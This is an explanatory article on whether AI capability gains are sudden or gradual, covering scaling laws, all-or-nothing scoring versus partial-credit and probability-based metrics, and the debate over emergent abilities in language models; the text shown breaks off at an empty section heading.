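# Partial credit, step-level scoring and continuous metrics for telling sudden from gradual gains in AI capability

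## Capability curves, thresholds and inflection points

A capability curve plots how well AI systems perform a task against a measure of how large or advanced they are. Researchers draw these curves mostly for language models, which learn from text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). On many tests the curve climbs steadily, but on some it stays near zero across successive models and then rises sharply. The larger models may have gained an ability that the smaller ones lacked entirely, or the smaller ones may have been improving all along on a test too coarse to register it. Evaluation designers try to distinguish these explanations by giving credit for partly finished work, examining the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, and testing whether a smooth curve fits the data as well as one with a sudden break.

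### The horizontal axis

The vertical axis usually shows the share of test problems solved. The horizontal axis shows the scale variable, which can be parameter count, training compute, training loss or release date. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Training loss measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, so lower is better. Release date is the crudest of the four, since a year of progress mixes more compute with better data and better methods.

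A threshold can move a long way depending on whether scale is measured in parameters or training compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) compares two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Gopher rose clearly above guessing on many of the topics at 280 billion parameters, while Chinchilla did so at 70 billion. Both models reached that level at about 5·10^23 FLOPs of training compute, because DeepMind trained Chinchilla on far more text.

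The scale of the horizontal axis also affects how sudden a gain looks. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) described how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did three-digit addition. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version 8%, and the 175-billion version 80%. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the size by ten, the curve stays flat for a long stretch and then rises sharply at the end. On a linear axis, the flat part takes up roughly the first 3% of the width, and most of the plot is a steady rise between the last two models. Both plots are accurate. Researchers prefer the logarithmic axis because developers enlarge their models by multiples, but it also accounts for much of the apparent suddenness in the famous plots.

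Plotting scores against training loss can change the order of models along the horizontal axis, as well as the spacing between them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, then tested snapshots saved during training on twelve benchmarks. For each benchmark, the snapshots of all three sizes fell on a single curve when plotted against loss, so a small model with long training and a large model with short training scored alike if their losses were alike. This holds for a fixed body of text and a fixed way of cutting it into tokens. Loss is a much less reliable basis for comparing model families trained on different data.

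### The power law for training loss

Loss itself falls with scale in a very regular way. The usual formula is

L = cN^(−α) + L0

where N is the scale variable (here parameters), c and α are positive constants that researchers fit to the data, and L0 is a floor. The floor exists because text is not fully predictable, even for a perfect predictor. The part above the floor, L − L0, is the excess loss, and as Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, point out, a tenfold increase in N multiplies it by 10^(−α).

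DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study gives the constants c = 406.4, α = 0.34 and L0 = 1.69, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reproduces. With these values, a model with 1 billion parameters has an excess loss of 0.354 and a total loss of 2.04. At 10 billion parameters the figures are 0.162 and 1.85, and at 100 billion they are 0.074 and 1.76. Each tenfold increase removes 54% of the remaining excess, so the absolute gains shrink (0.19, then 0.09) although the law stays the same. This example assumes unlimited training text and so omits the original formula's data term, 410.7/D^0.28 for D tokens. With 300 billion tokens, that term would raise the floor by about 0.25. Researchers have disputed the exact constants since 2022, as *Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry* (2025) notes, but the form of the law remains in wide use.

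Ignoring the floor can produce a bend that does not reflect any sudden change. When both axes are logarithmic, the excess loss is a straight line, but the raw loss flattens as it nears L0. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), fits that omit the floor badly underestimate the exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives an example from the loss curve that OpenAI published for GPT-4. A pure power law fits the curve with an exponent of 0.067 and visible misfit (R² = 0.96). Adding a floor gives an exponent of 0.120 and a nearly perfect fit (R² = 0.9999).

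OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss using a scaling law that includes a floor on the loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction it made shortly after GPT-4's training began was accurate.

### All-or-nothing scores and the 2022 definition of emergence

Most people want to know whether a model can add or write a program that runs, rather than its loss for its own sake. Benchmarks for such skills mostly use all-or-nothing scoring, which gives each task 1 if the whole task is correct and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores over many tasks. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* illustrates the rule with the sum 100 plus 278. Answers of 376 and −9.34 both score 0, even though 376 is off by only two. The rule is sensible for many purposes,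 such as testing whether a program runs, but it discards information about how close a wrong answer was.

Wei and colleagues based their definition of emergence largely on curves of this kind. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and added that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a plot, performance stays near the level of random guessing up to some critical scale, then rises well above that level. They compared this to a phase transition in physics.

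"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks by many contributors. The test covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2·10^22 FLOPs, with the 13-billion-parameter version. Google's LaMDA showed the same pattern, rising at 10^23 FLOPs and 68 billion parameters. Leading models have long been able to solve such problems, but these results shaped the debate over sudden gains, including the objection that the scoring rule itself had produced the jumps.

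Wei and colleagues allowed that an ability can appear at different scales in different models. They listed 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which Google's PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Better training data may explain the difference.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, complain that writers on language models use "emergent" for sudden gains, surprising gains, and skills that nobody trained the model to have. In the study of complex systems, they say, emergence means that a simpler high-level description of a system becomes possible, as when fluid dynamics replaces the tracking of single molecules, and this doesn't require an abrupt change. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, largely agree, saying that an abrupt benchmark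 curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in that older sense. The plainer word "jump" avoids this dispute, but it also covers several different things.

### Four things called a jump

A discontinuity is a gap in the curve. For example, the curve would have one if every model up to 10 billion parameters succeeded at a task 2% of the time and every larger model succeeded 60% of the time, no matter how close its size was to 10 billion. No finite set of models can prove such a gap, because a very steep slope between two neighbouring points would look the same. GPT-3's addition scores are far from proving one, because the models that scored 8% and 80% differ thirteenfold in size.

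The closest candidates for sudden gains come from single training runs, where the horizontal axis is training time. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of small open models with many published snapshots. It tracked the probability that a model gave to the correct next token on simple prompts, such as one that calls for continuing a repeated string. The probability stayed very small and then jumped between one snapshot and the next, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the jump. The evidence is narrow, though. The largest model had 410 million parameters, the main experiments used one prompt at a time, and runs that differed only in their random starting values jumped at different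 moments. A jump during one training run also does not imply that capability jumps as model size increases.

A score can start rising faster without jumping. For example, it might gain two points for every tenfold increase in compute up to 10^23 FLOPs, and fifteen points for every tenfold increase after that. The slope changes at 10^23 FLOPs, but the score just past that point is almost the same as the score just before it. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern. On four of their twelve benchmarks, including MMLU and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. They call this emergence, and it may well meet the 2022 definition, but they describe a change in slope rather than a jump. The change also appeared on MMLU when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct choice. Researchers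 need statistical tests to decide whether such a change is a real break or the lower part of a smooth curve, because the two are hard to tell apart by eye.

An inflection point is where a curve stops bending upward and starts bending downward. Every S-shaped curve has one, and nothing need happen inside the system there. The GPT-4 report contains a law that shows why. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, OpenAI found that the negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems, fell roughly as a power of compute. For a single task with success rate p and compute C, the same law reads

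p = exp(−aC^(−k))

with a and k positive constants. Suppose k is 0.5 (a value picked for illustration) and a model succeeds 1% of the time. With ten times the compute the success rate is 23%, with a hundred times 63%, with a thousand times 86%. On a logarithmic compute axis this S-curve has its inflection point at a success rate of 37%. On a linear axis the same curve has it at 5%. A gap would survive that redrawing, and so would a sharp corner. A point that wanders from 37% to 5% when somebody changes the graph paper cannot mark an event in the model.

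Whether a rise in scores is surprising depends partly on the forecast. Suppose four small models score 2%, 4%, 7% and 12%, forecasters predict 17% for the fifth, and it scores 30%. A smooth curve that bends upward may pass through all five points, in which case the forecast was at fault. There was a similar surprise on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed to beat chance on it, and OpenAI's researchers suspected the model's design or its training objective. PaLM then beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had proposed. Hindsight Neglect is a more unusual case, because models did worse on it as they grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

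### Why the difference matters for safety thresholds

Developers and regulators set safety thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability, in cyberattack for instance, at which stronger safeguards must be in place. These thresholds lie on the vertical axis of a capability curve, whereas a threshold in the underlying ability would lie on the horizontal axis, at a point nobody chooses.

If the curve is smooth, evaluators can test weaker models, extrapolate, and prepare before a new model crosses the threshold. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered forecasts of its HumanEval results, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. Most of the forecasts were close, and OpenAI called such prediction important for safety. Extrapolation can fail completely if the curve is discontinuous, because the weaker models may score the same whether the next one is harmless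 or far past the threshold. A change of slope is less dangerous. Forecasts from models below the breakpoint will be too low, but the first models past it will show the new slope if developers enlarge their models in small enough steps.

Ganguli and colleagues argued early on that overall loss can fall smoothly while a single skill appears abruptly, much as seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day, and that a harmful skill could appear in the same way as addition. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), which surveys research on how abilities form during training, suggests that if researchers knew the loss at which a class of abilities tends to appear, they could prepare for it during a run. The value of 2.2 is one such threshold, but Du and colleagues could find it only by training models past it, so it offers little help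 in preparing for a dangerous skill that no model yet has.

Smooth improvement does not guarantee time to react, either. Suppose evaluators set a threshold of 20% success on a task that follows the law with k = 0.5. If one model scores 1%, a successor with ten times the compute scores 23%. The rise was predictable in principle, but predicting it would have required measuring very low success rates. A predecessor with a tenth of the first model's compute would have succeeded about once in two million attempts. OpenAI met the same limit on HumanEval. It left the 15 hardest problems out of its forecasts and fitted the law only to problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in a large number of attempts.

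## Whether all-or-nothing scoring creates sudden jumps

Success rates too low to measure can make steady progress look like a jump. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that a model family's error on each token may shrink steadily while a score that requires a perfect answer stays near zero and then climbs steeply. They also blamed apparent jumps on small test sets, which miss the rare successes of small models, and on the scarcity of large models, which leaves gaps in the upper part of the curve.

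### The product formula

Suppose the loss on the answer's tokens falls as a power of the parameter count N, as the loss on ordinary text does, so that it equals (N/c)^α with c > 0 and α < 0. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token, so the model's probability of picking that token is exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows.

Now suppose that the answer has L tokens and that the scoring rule demands all of them. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the probabilities multiply:

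accuracy ≈ [exp(−(N/c)^α)]^L

Unlike all-or-nothing scoring, token edit distance counts mistakes. It is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. For an answer of L tokens, each correct with probability p, the average distance is L(1 − p) if we ignore insertions and deletions, so it is proportional to the error rate per token.

The consequences are easier to see with a positive exponent. From here on α is positive and c absorbs the old constant, so the loss per token is cN^(−α) and the formula becomes

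accuracy = exp(−LcN^(−α))

In a hypothetical example, α = 0.5, the answer is five tokens long, and the loss is 1 per token at 1 billion parameters.

| Parameters | One token right | All five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 73% | 21% | 1.4 |
| 100 billion | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 1 trillion | 97% | 85% | 0.2 |

Accuracy rises from almost zero to 21% between the first two models, although the loss falls by the same factor from each row to the next. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would score zero about half the time, and the accuracy curve would then seem to start from no ability.

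### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and to add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. They scored the same outputs by accuracy and by token edit distance. As model size increased, accuracy jumped when the answer had four or five digits, while token edit distance improved steadily. When they generated more test questions, every model scored above chance, even on accuracy.

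There were only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so a sudden jump between those two sizes would not show up under either score. The results on answer length are better evidence for the formula because they don't depend on how the model sizes are spaced. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, and edit distance rose roughly in proportion to length.

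For other model families they had to work from published results. They first screened BIG-Bench numerically for jumps, and at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed a possible one. They then checked a list of emergent abilities compiled by hand by Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, where jumps appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics. Over 92% of the jumps on that list appeared under either Exact String Match, an all-or-nothing score, or Multiple Choice Grade, which gives 1 if the model puts the most probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise.

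These counts are weaker than they look. Several of the 39 metrics measure social bias, where nobody was looking for a sudden gain in ability. The 92% also needs a baseline, since two metrics that score most of the tasks would collect most of the jumps even if the choice of metric made no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues had a partial answer to this. BIG-Bench often scores one task by several metrics, and the jumps didn't show up under the others. They also warned that chance alone could produce some jumps, given about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families. (That makes 88,000 combinations, although they put the total at about a million.)

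Their test on LaMDA avoids the baseline problem by holding the task and the model fixed. LaMDA's outputs were available through BIG-Bench, so they could rescore the tasks on which it jumped under Multiple Choice Grade. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a standard set of small photographs. Reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters also seemed to improve suddenly when they scored 1 only for getting every character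 in a set right. These experiments show that a scoring rule can make smooth improvement look like a jump, but not how many of the published jumps arose that way. Schaeffer and colleagues said explicitly that language models might still have emergent abilities.

### What the formula predicts

The product formula is more specific than the general claim that harsh scoring exaggerates progress. Taking logarithms twice gives

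log(−log accuracy) = log(Lc) − α log N

The left-hand side is the transformed success rate, F. If the formula holds, F falls linearly with the logarithm of scale, with slope −α for answers of any length.

The position of the inflection point follows from the same formula. Write x for LcN^(−α), the total loss on the answer, so that accuracy is e^(−x). On a logarithmic scale axis the slope of the curve is proportional to x·e^(−x), which is largest when x = 1. The inflection point is therefore always at an accuracy of 1/e, or 37%, for any L, c and α. On a linear axis the second derivative is zero when x = 1 + 1/α. That puts the inflection point at 5% for α = 0.5 and at 14% for α = 1. (The HumanEval law has the same form, which is why it gave the same 37% and 5%.)

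In this formula, multiplying the answer length L by five moves the curve to the right by a factor of 5^(1/α) in scale, or 25 when α = 0.5, without changing its shape. At its steepest, the curve rises at a rate of 0.85α per tenfold increase in scale, or 42 percentage points when α = 0.5, whether the answer has five tokens or fifty. Longer answers looked sharper in the plots because the models tested were near the bottom of the curve for long answers and on its upper part for short ones.

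Edit distance works the same way. Dividing it by L and subtracting the result from 1 gives exp(−cN^(−α)), which is the accuracy curve for a one-token answer. Switching from accuracy to edit distance therefore moves the curve to the left, so smaller models show measurable progress, but it doesn't make the curve less steep at its steepest point.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, describes the effect of length differently in *Emergent abilities and grokking*. He plots the chance that k coins all come up heads against the chance that one does, and the curve gets sharper as k grows. Both descriptions are correct because they use different horizontal axes. For success on the whole answer to rise from 10% to 90%, success per token has to rise from 63% to 98% for five tokens, but only from 95.5% to 99.8% for fifty. The second range is far narrower, but reducing an already small error rate takes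 a large increase in scale, so the two rises cover the same distance when scale is plotted logarithmically.

The most useful test is how much a model has to grow for its accuracy to rise from 10% to 90%. The total loss x is 2.30 at 10% accuracy and 0.105 at 90%, so the loss per token has to fall by a factor of 22, again regardless of length. That takes 1.34/α factors of ten in scale. The model has to grow about 480-fold if α = 0.5, and nearly 10,000-fold if α = 0.34, the Chinchilla exponent for ordinary text. Going from 37% to 90% takes almost three times as many factors of ten as going from 10% to 37%.

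A rise over a much narrower range of scale is evidence against the formula. A benchmark that went from 10% to 90% within a tenfold increase in scale would need an exponent of at least 1.34, and one that did so within a doubling would need about 4.5. The formula could still fit with an exponent that large, but the loss on each token would then have fallen sharply within a doubling of scale, so the scoring could no longer explain the jump.

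GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition allow a rough check. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model scored 80%. Fitting the formula to both scores gives an α of about 0.93 and a predicted score of 0.6% at 6 billion parameters, and the models below that size did score under 1%. The formula fits reasonably well, but its constants were chosen to match two of the three numbers, and the third is only an upper limit. With α = 0.34, the formula predicts only 35% at 175 billion parameters, so either the loss on the digits of a sum fell much faster than the loss on ordinary text, or the formula leaves something out.

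### Whether the loss on the answer falls smoothly

The power law for loss describes an average over all the training text, and the answers to one kind of question are a tiny part of that text. Du and colleagues note of their own method that the loss on a particular answer differs from the training loss and can depend on other things, such as model size. Course slides from Stanford (2026) include a similar objection, that the whole argument requires an underlying scaling law. Schaeffer and colleagues say they use the power law only as an illustration, but their argument still requires the loss on the answer to fall smoothly, and evaluators have to check that for each task.

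Wei and colleagues measured this loss for LaMDA on six BIG-Bench tasks with jumps. On all six, the loss improved across the small models while their scores stayed near chance, which supports the idea of hidden progress. On the three tasks that required the model to write out an answer, however, the loss curve also had an elbow at the scale where the score jumped. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei stressed one of these three, transliteration into the International Phonetic Alphabet, where he saw a large kink that broke the earlier trend.

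A kink of this kind matters because a single power law can't produce one. The curve cN^(−α) falls more and more slowly when plotted against the logarithm of scale. So if the loss starts to fall faster at some scale, either the power law or something other than scale has changed.

Differences in training data may explain part of LaMDA's jump. Wei and colleagues report that the versions with 8.6 and 29 billion parameters were each trained on 132 billion tokens, the 69-billion version on 292 billion, and the 137-billion version on 674 billion. The models past the jump were therefore larger and also trained on much more text. This can't explain the change of slope that Du and colleagues found on MMLU, even under a continuous metric, because all of their models were trained on the same mix of text.

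### Tokens that depend on each other

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false but defend it as an approximation that reproduces the published curves. Part of the assumption is unnecessary, because probabilities can be multiplied without it. A language model writes one token at a time, and Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, writes the probability of a whole output as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. This product is exact when the model samples from its own probabilities. Evaluators introduce the approximation when they replace the separate probabilities with one average success rate.

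The error can be large. Suppose each of five tokens is right 80% of the time. If mistakes in different tokens are independent, the whole answer is right 33% of the time. If they always occur together, every answer is either entirely right or wrong in every token, and the whole answer is right 80% of the time. Partial credit would add nothing in the second case, because no answer would be partly correct.

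Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how constant success per step stays over a long task. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. This required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost always right on the first word. Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best model in that experiment, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on single turns also declined as the task went on.

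To find out why, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors. At turn 100, the models did worse than at the start even when the record had no errors, and they did worse still as the share of errors rose. Errors in the record did not affect models that reason at length before answering.

The two effects change different scores. An all-or-nothing score is already zero after the first mistake, so later mistakes can't lower it. They do increase the edit distance, which is then no longer proportional to a fixed error rate and may itself change quite abruptly. All-or-nothing accuracy does fall when a model gets worse at later steps even after getting every earlier one right. It then falls faster with length L than p^L, which assumes a constant per-step accuracy p.

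For long texts, dependence may work in the model's favour. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that a small share of tokens, roughly 5% to 10%, carries most of the risk, while the rest become easier to predict as the text goes on. They replace the single error rate e with two:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here k of the n tokens are key tokens. If k grows more slowly than n, accuracy declines more gently than the familiar calculation suggests, in which a 1% error rate per token leaves a 37% chance of getting 100 tokens right. Their argument combines other people's results, and they concede that nobody has yet measured its three quantities together on one benchmark. If they are right, and the error on key tokens follows a power law, the L in the product formula should count only key tokens. This would shift the curve to the left without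 changing its shape. It would make little difference for a five-digit sum.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection about scoring. In an appendix to the 2022 paper, they took three BIG-Bench tasks that require a written answer and scored them with every metric BIG-Bench provided, including some that give partial credit. BLEU and ROUGE reward an answer for sharing words and phrases with a reference answer, and BLEURT uses a trained model to rate the similarity. The jumps remained under every metric, and they concluded that exact matching could not fully explain them.

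Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a metric can give partial credit and still be far from linear in the error rate. BLEU, for example, takes the geometric mean of the match rates for sequences of one, two, three and four words. A geometric mean is zero if any of its parts is zero, so a perfect three-word answer scores 0 because it has no four-word sequence to match. In simulations where the error per token fell smoothly, BLEU and one version of ROUGE both rose sharply. This considerably weakens the evidence from those two metrics. The simulations didn't include BLEURT, so the BLEURT results in the appendix still need another explanation.

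Wei and colleagues also pointed to jumps on multiple-choice tests. The product formula can't explain these, because the model makes only one choice and L is 1. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute them instead to the way the score switches from 0 to 1 when the correct option becomes the model's top choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form, in which a binary benchmark measures the probability that a continuous score Z exceeds a cutoff τ. Barak compares this to an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher with training and who eventually starts to clear a one-metre hurdle.

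All-or-nothing scoring makes a benchmark's average jump only if a large share of the questions switch from wrong to right at nearly the same model scale. If they switch at different scales, the average rises gradually. A jump therefore also requires the questions to be similar in difficulty for the models. The LaMDA result is good evidence that scoring produced jumps this way on some BIG-Bench tasks. But Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that jumps also occur in the literature with one-step predictions and continuous metrics.

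Later studies have looked for abrupt changes under continuous measures from the start. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that repeated training runs still split into two groups when it replaced exact matching with a continuous score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in training. These measures describe the language a model produces rather than its success at a task, and changes during training provide little evidence about jumps between model sizes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

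### Whole-task success and the choice of metric

Many critics accept that changing the metric can smooth the curve but deny that this settles much. Wei argues that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, so partial credit for a near miss doesn't help test whether the model can add. Wei also argues that any scale for awarding partial credit would be arbitrary. A participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, argues that a system that can design 90% of a pathogen may be tolerable, while one that can design all of it may be catastrophic.

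This argument is about the importance of sudden jumps and the product formula is about their mechanism, so both can be right. Smoothness matters to anyone who wants warning of a jump. Wei agrees that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it let researchers predict the score they care about, but when he wrote, he had seen no substantial evidence that one did. OpenAI's HumanEval forecasts come close to such evidence, but OpenAI extrapolated the pass rate itself rather than a substitute.

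Another objection in the LessWrong discussion is that researchers chose the smooth metrics after seeing the jumps. Any steadily rising curve can be made straight by stretching the vertical axis, and anyone who already has the data can work out how, so a straight line obtained this way has no predictive value. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a related complaint to Quanta Magazine, that the 2023 paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance which metrics will show an abrupt improvement.

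The objection applies more to some tests than to others. Edit distance uses information that accuracy discards, so it can separate two models that both score zero on accuracy, which no rescaling of accuracy could do. Another participant replied that partial credit for nearly correct answers is an ordinary idea that researchers might well have used anyway. The Brier score is easier to defend than edit distance because it was already one of BIG-Bench's metrics, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues adapted edit distance to tokens themselves. The objection applies most to the transformed success rate, since it is the kind of double logarithm that could straighten a curve after the fact. That measure becomes informative when evaluators fit the line to small models and publish the forecast before they test a larger one.

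Such a forecast also requires knowing what the steps are. A sum divides naturally into the digits of its answer, which the evaluator knows in advance. Barak thinks that many real tasks, especially those that need reasoning, also consist of parts that must all succeed, but that nobody may know how to divide them into simple, predictable parts before a model has solved them. In that case, he argues, researchers could forecast a model's loss exactly and still not know which tasks it would solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

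## Continuous metrics taken from a model's probabilities

An evaluator who can read a model's probabilities doesn't have to know how a task divides into parts. The model gives some probability to the correct answer even on questions it gets wrong, so metrics built on these probabilities can show an improvement before the model's answer changes. That doesn't necessarily mean they make jumps predictable or make them disappear.

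### The formulas

Take a multiple-choice question x with K options, y₁ to y_K, and call the correct one y\*. The log-likelihood of the correct answer is a sum over its tokens:

log P(y\* | x) = Σ_t log P(token t of y\* | x and the earlier tokens of y\*)

The log probability of the correct answer is zero when the model gives that answer a probability of 1, and it becomes more negative as the probability shrinks. The product formula uses the negative of this value, which is the loss on the answer.

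In P(y\* | x), the correct answer competes with everything else the model might write, including text that isn't one of the options. The probability of the correct choice counts only the competition among the options:

q\* = P(y\* | x) / [P(y₁ | x) + … + P(y_K | x)]

Each wrong option has a share q_i by the same rule, and all the shares add up to 1. Accuracy is 1 if q\* is the largest share and 0 otherwise. The Brier score uses all of the shares:

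B = Σ_i (q_i − z_i)²

where z_i is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. A perfect answer scores 0, certainty about a wrong option scores 2, and equal shares on four options score 0.75.

Token edit distance compares two pieces of text. Let d(i, j) be the distance between the first i tokens of the model's answer and the first j tokens of the correct one. Then d(i, 0) = i, d(0, j) = j, and otherwise

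d(i, j) = min[d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + m]

where m is 0 if the two latest tokens match and 1 if they differ. The three terms stand for a deletion, an insertion and a replacement.

### One question at five stages of training

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, the answer choices are 408, 418, 398 and 391, and each digit is one token. The table shows a hypothetical model at five training snapshots.

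| Snapshot | P(408) | Log-likelihood | Shares of 408, 418, 398, 391 | Brier score | Top choice | Edit distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | −3.91 | 10%, 20%, 50%, 20% | 1.14 | 398 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 8% | −2.53 | 20%, 30%, 40%, 10% | 0.90 | 398 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 18% | −1.71 | 30%, 40%, 20%, 10% | 0.70 | 418 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 36% | −1.02 | 45%, 35%, 15%, 5% | 0.45 | 408 | 0 | 1 |
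| 5 | 72% | −0.33 | 80%, 10%, 6%, 4% | 0.06 | 408 | 0 | 1 |

Between the first two snapshots, the top choice stays at 398. The log-likelihood, the correct option's share and the Brier score all improve, while accuracy and edit distance do not change. At the third snapshot, the model switches to a wrong answer closer to the right one, so the edit distance falls. Accuracy changes only at the fourth snapshot.

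Edit distance is therefore not continuous when the evaluator scores only the model's most probable answer, because it changes in whole tokens and only when that answer changes. It becomes continuous if the evaluator averages over many sampled answers. With answers sampled according to the shares in the table, the average distance is 1.8, 1.4, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.34. Averaging also makes accuracy continuous, since the model picks 408 in 10%, 20%, 30%, 45% and 80% of samples. Much of the abruptness on a single multiple-choice question comes from taking only the top choice.

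The log-likelihood can also improve when the model has learned nothing about which option is right, because it has become more likely to reply with one of the listed numbers. If the probability of 408 rises from 2% to 8% while the combined probability of the other three rises from 6% to 24%, the log-likelihood improves by 1.39, but each option's share of the four options' total probability does not change.

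### How the wrong options affect accuracy

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports a more pessimistic result than the 2023 paper on metric choice, which also had Rylan Schaeffer as lead author. It considers a four-option question on which a model gives the correct answer a 40% probability. The model answers correctly if the other 60% is spread evenly over the wrong options, at 20% each, but wrongly if it is all on one of them.

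On a four-option question, the model answers correctly if the correct option has more than 50% of the total probability on the four options, and incorrectly if it has less than 25%. Between 25% and 50%, the result depends on how the rest is divided among the other three options. The raw probability P(y\* | x) is less informative, because the model picks an option with a probability of 2% if the others have 1% each. So a forecaster could predict the log-likelihood of every correct answer exactly and still not know the accuracy.

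Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this matters by testing five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Some families contained models of several sizes, and others were snapshots of a single model in training. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the score and training compute across the models in a family. They then compared the distribution of these correlations between metrics.

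On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood. Converting log-likelihoods to probabilities did not change the rank correlations, because it preserves the order of the models. Dividing the probabilities by their total over the listed options cut the share of questions above 0.75 to 40%. The Brier score, which is calculated from these normalized probabilities, did about as badly, and accuracy did worse. The metrics ranked in the same order in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic tested.

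Part of the final drop, from shares to accuracy, occurs because accuracy on a single question is either 0 or 1. It therefore can't correlate perfectly with compute, even if the models switch from wrong to right once and never switch back. With eight models, the rank correlation is 0.87 if the switch comes in the middle and 0.58 if only the last model is right. The drop from 90% to 40% can't be explained this way, because a share can take any value between 0 and 1, so it is better evidence that the wrong options are the cause.

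Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a large benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only if one of the two was close to beating the correct answer. The average probability on wrong options across a benchmark doesn't show how often that happens. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, and were somewhat encouraged that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. But for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. They did not test any forecast on held-out larger models, so the study doesn't show how much better such forecasts would be.

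In the 2023 paper, LaMDA's jumps disappeared when the metric was changed to the Brier score. The 2024 results are consistent with that, because a smooth curve can still be hard to extrapolate. But they make it less likely that an evaluator can forecast a jump in accuracy just by plotting a continuous metric.

### Turns that remain under continuous metrics

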